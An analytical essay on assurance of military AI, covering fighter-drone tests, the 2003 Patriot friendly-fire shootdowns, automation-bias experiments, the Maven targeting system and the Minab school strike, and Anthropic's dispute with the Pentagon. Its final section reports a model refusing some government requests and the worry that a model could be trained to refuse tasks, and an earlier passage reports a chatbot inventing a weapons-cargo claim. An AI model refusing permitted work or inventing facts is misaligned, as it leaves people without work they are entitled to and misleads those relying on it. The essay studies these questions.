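Official statements suggest, though imprecisely, that a person currently orders each launch. Before the YFQ-42A fired its first missile, the Air Force flew it with inert weapons to check that it carried out "operator commands" exactly, according to a release that Rogoway quotes. If the aircraft can only attack targets that an operator selects, it needs no senior review. However, the release describes tests and does not commit the Air Force to having an operator order every launch.

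By the end of November 2026, both prototypes had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A did so first, as *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in July. The YFQ-42A followed in November over the Mojave Desert, launching from an internal bay at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). A digital target is sensible for a first shot, because the main question is whether the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and receives its data. But such a test can't show whether the aircraft would tell an enemy fighter from a friendly one.

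In September, pictures showed the YFQ-44A with air-to-ground weapons. Newdick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*, takes this as a sign that the aircraft may get a broader strike role. Camouflage and civilian traffic would make targets on the ground considerably harder to identify.

The AI's access to sensors is also improving. In the April tests, the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft by itself, which closed one of the main gaps in the earlier trials. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. However, an intercept only requires the AI to reach an aircraft that its sensor has found, not to decide whether anyone should attack it.

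In October an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A from his cockpit for the first time. F-22s will be the first fighters to direct the new drones, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). A pilot who may have to authorise an attack is then in much the same position as the pilots in the trust experiments, but must also fly his own jet. If he commands two drones and each proposes a target every 30 seconds, he has at most 15 seconds for each decision. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the Air Force planned to fly the drones with crewed aircraft in a large exercise called Emerald Flag. Such exercises could show how carefully busy pilots check the drones' proposals.

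Jamming could prevent the pilot's decision from reaching the drone. The Air Force could then have the drone hold its fire and fly home, or let it attack any enemy aircraft it found within a set area. The same flight software and safety monitors would work for either choice.

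## The Patriot missile's friendly-fire deaths in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missiles killed three coalition airmen: the two crew of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of an American F/A-18 on 2 April. The US Army had tested the Patriot, an air-defence system in service since 1984, and put trained operators in charge of it. Engineers had written its target-classification rules by hand, so the opacity of neural networks can't explain the deaths.

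In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, far above the crowded airspace where the Patriot works. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but that changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. The current US directive exempts supervised defensive weapons of this kind from senior review.

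### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmissions, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery challenged it electronically and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. They had followed their rules of engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

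Several safeguards should have shown the crew that the Tornado was friendly. Two were modes of Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which a radar unit sends a signal and friendly aircraft answer automatically.

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Mode 4 IFF, which is encrypted | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's did not answer, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning |
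| Mode 1 IFF, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Voice and data links to battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Routes and procedures for returning aircraft | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions, and the procedure for a failed IFF was useless to a crew who didn't know theirs had failed |

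These safeguards were less independent than they look. The Ministry of Defence thought the poor communications might also explain why the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes. A Mode 4 response alone would have prevented the shootdown. A delay in firing would probably have prevented it too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired.

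On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook his jet for a missile, and the battalion's command centre agreed. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile, apparently heading for its position. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between different kinds of sensor.

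The officer directing the battle from the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The crew could have opened a display showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked it, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed sources.

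Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. US Central Command said the operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley says radar interference had created a track where there was nothing, and the interceptor's seeker then found the jet while searching for a target. If he is right, even a perfect IFF reply from White's jet might not have prevented the launch. The battalion's data recorders could have helped settle this, but Riggs reports that none was working.

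### Which part of the assurance failed

The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Ministry of Defence concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Training made the problem worse, because the US Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army had cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

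Both faults followed from a mistaken assumption about operating conditions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, missiles were rare and there were many friendly aircraft. The Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and almost certainly succeeded each time. Assurance that it could stop missiles, the task it was designed for, was therefore justified, but that assurance did not cover its ability to avoid firing on friendly aircraft.

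More testing might not have helped, because the Army had not acted on the results it already had. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley says that operational tests before 2003 had produced some of the same kinds of incident. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs describes false missile tracks at a battery in Jordan before the invasion, which nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about. Dstl wants assurance cases to include this sort of contrary evidence.

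Human operators were supposed to catch the software's errors. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond what the software showed them, and about a minute to use it. Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war, or more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots engaged. When real missiles are so rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false.

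Suppose the software detects every missile but misclassifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. In a heavy attack with 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights, it would raise 500 correct alarms and, on average, half a false one. A crew that fired at every alarm would almost always be right. In Iraq, the same software would have raised nine correct alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of that crew's targets would have been friendly. If 99% of friendly aircraft answered an IFF challenge, and crews held fire whenever they got an answer, the number of friendly aircraft fired on would fall from 41 to about 0.4.

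The Patriots' actual record was much better than one error in 1,000. They shot down two aircraft in 41,000 friendly flights, or one in every 20,500. About 60 Patriot units took part, so there were up to 2.5 million possible encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft, although many flights never came near most of the units. By that count, fewer than one encounter in a million ended in a shootdown. Yet two of the eleven targets the Patriots engaged as missiles were friendly aircraft.

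Testers could hardly have measured such a low rate beforehand. To show with 95% confidence that the system would shoot down fewer than one in 20,500 friendly flights, they would have needed about 61,500 flights without a shootdown, 1.5 times as many as were flown in the whole war.

### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the machine's reliability, also depends on the conditions. Firing at every alarm would reflect well-calibrated trust during a heavy attack but would be disastrous over Iraq, even with the same software.

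*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. Participants then had to recall how one image had been marked, and a robot gave its own opinion. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its answers were random. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answers 58% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

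The task was deliberately difficult and unlike real targeting, and the participants were not soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, studied a problem closer to the Patriot's. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. They changed it in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. In a comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries, the figures were about 12% and 11%. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made little difference in either group.

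Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their training may explain it. But the cadets also got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers also randomised whether the advice was correct, regardless of its label, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing that had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. Relying on such claims is sensible if they are usually true, but the Patriot crews came to rely on their system in the same way, after the Army had told them to trust it.

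Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in studies where specialists worked on realistic tasks.

The Patriot crews' behaviour varied too. Riggs reports that there were hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, so crews must have held their fire nearly every time. About 100 miles south of the battery that shot down White, another crew saw the other F/A-18 in his flight displayed as a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but waited, examined its flight data and held fire. They had more time because they were further from the front. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the battery that shot them down had waited, but its operators believed a missile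 was about to hit them.

### Whether people do better without automation

People also shoot at the wrong targets when they make the decision themselves. On the day the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at An Nasiriyah. Investigators blamed factors including poor communications and a changed battle plan, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). A day later an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his jet, AP reported.

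In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose crew ejected. The Navy found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks, but the crew believed they were working.

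More friendly-fire shootdowns followed in 2026. In March, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. In December, the US lost an F-16 to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). All seven airmen aboard the four aircraft survived.

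Human control does not prevent friendly fire, but these cases can't show whether it is safer than automation, because they give the number of mistakes but not the number of opportunities to make one. Few of the cases involved people working without machines. The *Gettysburg*'s crew relied on electronic identification, as the Patriot crews did. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as the opposite error because, in their account, the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is also hard to classify, because both people and software helped select targets in that war.

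Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, supports human control even though his own judgment once failed. As a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software could have helped by flagging contradictions, but that people should make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the sky, which he calls structured and predictable. Both Patriot shootdowns happened in the sky, which is a reason to doubt this.

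A fair comparison would put the same crews in a simulator under three arrangements: deciding without the software's classification, supervising the automatic mode, and letting it run unsupervised. Each test would include a realistic ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles, along with IFF failures and false tracks that the crews did not expect. Testers would have to count missiles that got through as well as friendly aircraft shot down, because a crew that never fires would otherwise get a perfect score.

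Testers could do this without 61,500 flights by measuring separately how often the software produces a false track and how often crews fire at one. If crews rejected 60 independent false tracks without a mistake, testers could be 95% confident that crews would fire at fewer than 5% of false tracks. In the example with 41 false alarms, a rate of 5% would still mean firing at about two friendly aircraft.

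### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. This moved the decision to someone outside the battery, which greatly reduced the system's autonomy without any change to its software. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

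The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Britain's inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army increased oversight of decisions to fire, and began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teach them to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially. Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews met situations they had not practised.

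The Air Force's restriction was the clearest limit on autonomy. It was ordered after three deaths, despite earlier warnings from exercises and tests. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission to fire, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop, so the restriction did not harm the coalition.

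## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, software that proposes targets or actions to a person. It can't fire a weapon, unlike a Patriot battery in automatic mode, which fires unless someone stops it. The US military used Maven to help choose what to attack in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day of the war, a strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children.

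Maven grew out of a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. Google was the programme's first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of the system, computer vision that finds objects in drone and satellite imagery and a single display that combines many sources of data.

Shabibi also recounts an early case, which the journalist Katrina Manson revealed in a book this year. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third man lost his arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. A person ordered the attack, but it probably would not have happened if the software had not detected the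 vehicle.

### From sensor data to a strike order

By 2026 Maven supported nearly every stage of an attack. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes the process from sensor data to damage assessment. Rudaw reports that Maven recommends which bombers and munitions to use, and quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley: "We've gone from identifying the target to actioning that target - all from one system." According to Air Force Times, Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

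| Step | What the software does | What people normally do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Combines satellite, drone, radar and signals data with intelligence reports | Maintain the databases that record what each site is |
| Find targets | Marks objects in imagery and nominates targets | Check the evidence and decide what goes on the list |
| Set priorities | Ranks the targets | Accept or change the order |
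| Choose a weapon | Recommends aircraft and munitions within range | Accept or change the match |
| Check the law | Drafts a justification | Review it, usually with a lawyer |
| Order the strike | Sends the task to a unit | Approve the target and launch the weapon |
| Assess the result | Helps to estimate the damage | Decide whether to strike again |

The last column shows the usual division of work in US targeting. The Pentagon has not published how its staff divided the work in Iran, or how much of each file they read.

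### What is known about the strike

The main facts about Minab come from an Associated Press investigation and a United Nations fact-finding mission, not from anonymous officials. The AP found that at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The UN mission concluded that there were two cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

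The mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact. The missiles hit the target planners had set, so more testing of the missiles would not have prevented the children's deaths. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

The reason planners chose the school is less certain. Bloomberg published the fullest account on 18 September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises that account, US databases had for years listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, whose base was next door. Walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 satellite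 image showed a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff later fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it is not clear why they expected this. The military had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, leaving US Central Command, which ran the war, with one specialist instead of ten. No one on those teams reviewed the site before the launch.

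CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The two accounts are compatible if that platform and Maven are separate systems, but they suggest different remedies. If users relied on a check that did not exist, engineers could add one, but if officials dismissed warnings they could see, another warning would do little unless someone had to resolve it before a strike could go ahead.

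Some reports have played down the role of AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. They are probably right about the origin of the error, since people created the record and failed to update it. But over-reliance on Maven could still explain why nobody caught the error later.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed, Torpey reports. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. But after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies, so the Minab record was probably not the only bad one.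 According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

The Pentagon has released very little. A preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault by 12 March, an official told Michigan Public (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official there attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November to release the findings. They were still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and none appear to have become public since. The claim of over-reliance on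 Maven therefore still depends on accounts from people whom outsiders cannot question.

### The gap in the weapons rules

The US directive on autonomous weapons probably does not cover Maven, because Maven only proposes targets. The directive also would not require senior review of a cruise missile that flies to coordinates a person has approved. The software that recommended the target at Minab and the missile that hit it could therefore both be exempt from the extra scrutiny that autonomous weapons receive.

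Stricter rules on autonomous weapons would not necessarily prevent strikes like the one on the Minab school. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) describes a bill from Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin that would require a person to decide "when and how" such weapons are launched. If a person approved the Minab strike, as seems likely, it would have met this requirement.

Some rules do apply to Maven. The law of war applies to every attack, and the Pentagon's testing manual covers AI that proposes targets, although the Barrier Removal Board might waive the manual's requirements. Britain's JSP 936 would cover a similar British system. CSIS has proposed a wider definition of an autonomous weapon system, which might bring Maven under the US directive if recommending a target counts as selecting it.

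*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) also points out that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm. In 2003, commanders restricted the US Army's Patriot batteries after the batteries killed three coalition airmen. In March 2026, weeks after Minab, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. Officials had probably been preparing this change before the strike. No restriction on Maven's use is publicly known, though officials may have imposed one privately.

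### How much time people had for each target

Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed the targets, so any estimate of review time per target depends on an assumed number of reviewers.

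If *N* reviewers each worked 12 hours and together reviewed all 1,000 targets that day, with one reviewer per target, the average time per target would be *N* × 12 hours ÷ 1,000, or about 43 × *N* seconds. If three people had to check every target separately, each check would get a third of that time.

| Assumed number of reviewers | One check per target | Three separate checks per target |
|---|---|---|
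| 2 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds each |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 2.4 minutes each |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes each |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 12 minutes each |

The first row could describe two senior officers who shared the final approvals in 12-hour shifts. They would have had less than a minute and a half for each target, however many analysts had prepared the files. The other rows give reviewers more time per target, but they don't account for breaks or rejected targets. If reviewers had rejected half of the proposals, they would have had to examine 2,000, with half as long for each.

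Reviewers may also have had much longer, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war and staff could have examined many of the first day's targets beforehand. With ten days to prepare, 20 reviewers would have had 2.4 hours per target. The pace also fell later. At the 38-day average of about 342 targets a day, the same reviewers would have had 42 minutes for each.

"Seconds per target" is therefore a plausible description of final approval on the first day, but not necessarily of the whole review. Catching the error at Minab would not have taken long. If comparing a site with a recent satellite image and a public map takes five minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take about 83 hours, or one 12-hour shift for seven people. Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for additional confirmations, and this may well have contributed. But the check is so short that its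 absence suggests a larger problem: either nobody was responsible for it, or those who were thought the software had already done it.

### Whether human approval is a real check

President Trump told *Time* in April that he would not allow AI to make lethal decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. The legal argument for relying on human decisions is that the law of war requires the people who plan and order attacks to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. As long as a commander decides, that duty belongs to an identifiable person who, unlike software, can be put on trial for breaching it.

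The UN mission's report supports part of this argument. The mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and it did not need a special rule about AI to do so. But if the mission is right, the strike broke the law even though a human made the decision. The human decision only meant that people were responsible for the violation, and so far nobody has publicly been held to account.

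*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September questioned whether human approval is enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to confirm that targets are legitimate, and that design flaws can have outsized effects because software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. Automation bias makes this worse.

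Their case is strong, but speed may not be the main reason. An officer who approves a target usually sees the same record that the software used. If the record labels a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the ranking and the draft legal justification will both be based on that label. An officer could spend an hour reading the file and still approve the target. An independent source, such as a new image or an analyst who knows the town, would help more than extra time.

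Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that before AI was involved, such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchecked", and that AI which copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. AI can also introduce new errors. Torpey describes a separate episode in which a chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship.

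Four kinds of record would help to show whether approval in Iran was real or nominal:

- how long each reviewer had a target's file open, and which images and reports they looked at
- the date of the newest evidence about each site, any warnings that appeared, and who dismissed them
- how many proposals people rejected or changed, and why
- what each strike hit, according to someone outside the unit that ordered it

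The rejection rate also falls when the proposals improve, so commanders could test reviewers by adding known errors to the proposals during exercises. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 outdated records, their approval would be a meaningful check, but if they caught only two, it would be close to a formality, even if they had plenty of time.

The Senate's draft defence bill would require records of how autonomous weapons select their targets, but a requirement written for those weapons might not cover Maven. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's introduction in Somalia in 2017 reduced civilian harm, but the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used it, so its effect is hard to judge. The unreleased investigation into the Minab strike may answer some of these questions, because investigators were due to interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

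## Anthropic's refusal to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons

Anthropic makes Claude, the language model that reportedly ranked targets for US forces in Maven. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic justified the first exclusion mainly by arguing that its models were not yet reliable enough. Most weapons makers leave such limits to governments. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic in 2026 when the company refused to remove its limit on autonomous warfare.

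### From a contract term to two lawsuits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts.

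| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
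| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove its products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures before it |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
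| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The California case concerned a law against sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of an adversary and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising the Pentagon in public. One piece of evidence was an email to Amodei from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with him. Michael wrote on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

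The Washington court applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

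The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision appears to be public as of early December.

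Neither lawsuit is likely to restore the exclusions, because both are about how far the government may go in penalising a supplier it no longer wants. Lin ruled for Anthropic but wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### What Anthropic argued

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and did not oppose them in principle. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

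By "fully autonomous weapons", Amodei meant weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, with people "out of the loop entirely". This is probably narrower than the US directive's definition, which includes weapons that an operator supervises. Anthropic's refusal also did not cover decision-support systems, so Claude's reported use in Maven was within the company's terms.

His statement contains three separate reasons, and better evidence would affect them differently.

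The first is reliability. If a model completed tens of thousands of realistic trials without attacking a civilian vehicle, Anthropic would struggle to keep calling it unreliable in those conditions. But Amodei named no error rate or test that would satisfy him, so the company could have kept asking for more evidence. The evidence would also go out of date quickly, because engineers can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and have to train a new one to replace it.

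The second reason Amodei gave is that, without proper oversight, these weapons can't be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. If judgment here means performing harder tasks, such as recognising that soldiers are surrendering, this is another claim about reliability, which testers could in principle disprove, though not easily.

Amodei's third reason is that the weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Some guardrails are technical, but others are rules about who may launch such weapons, against whom, and who answers for the result. Even a weapon that identified targets perfectly would need those rules. In an essay that January, Amodei had also called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Making weapons more reliable would not ease that fear and could increase the danger, because a reliable weapon would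 carry out unlawful orders that soldiers can refuse.

The surveillance exclusion depends even less on reliability. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. His objection would be stronger if AI were better at assembling those records.

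The weapons exclusion was thus closer to a postponement than a permanent ban. It worked like an assurance requirement, with the supplier judging the evidence. Anthropic's judgement deserves attention because the company knows its models' weaknesses better than anyone. But it was no more independent than a programme manager who judges his own weapon, and it had a reputation for caution to protect.

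### What the Pentagon argued

Hegseth demanded access to Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose in defense of the Republic" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company may decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

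The principle is sound, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander can't rely on software whose maker might object during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the government in a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its exclusions. If so, that arrangement would have been unworkable during a missile attack.

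A fixed exclusion differs from a veto over operations because both sides know in advance what it rules out, and the military can plan to use something else. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy and the exceptions to it. She also found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

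The Washington court replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because a supplier that can't interrupt an operation today could still train next year's model to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, though nobody showed that this was deliberate obstruction. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it for operations. They would probably notice widespread refusals but might miss a subtle change.

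According to the district court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining objection was that it did not "trust" Anthropic. This distrust is a judgment about the company's attitude, largely separate from how trustworthy Claude is at any particular task.

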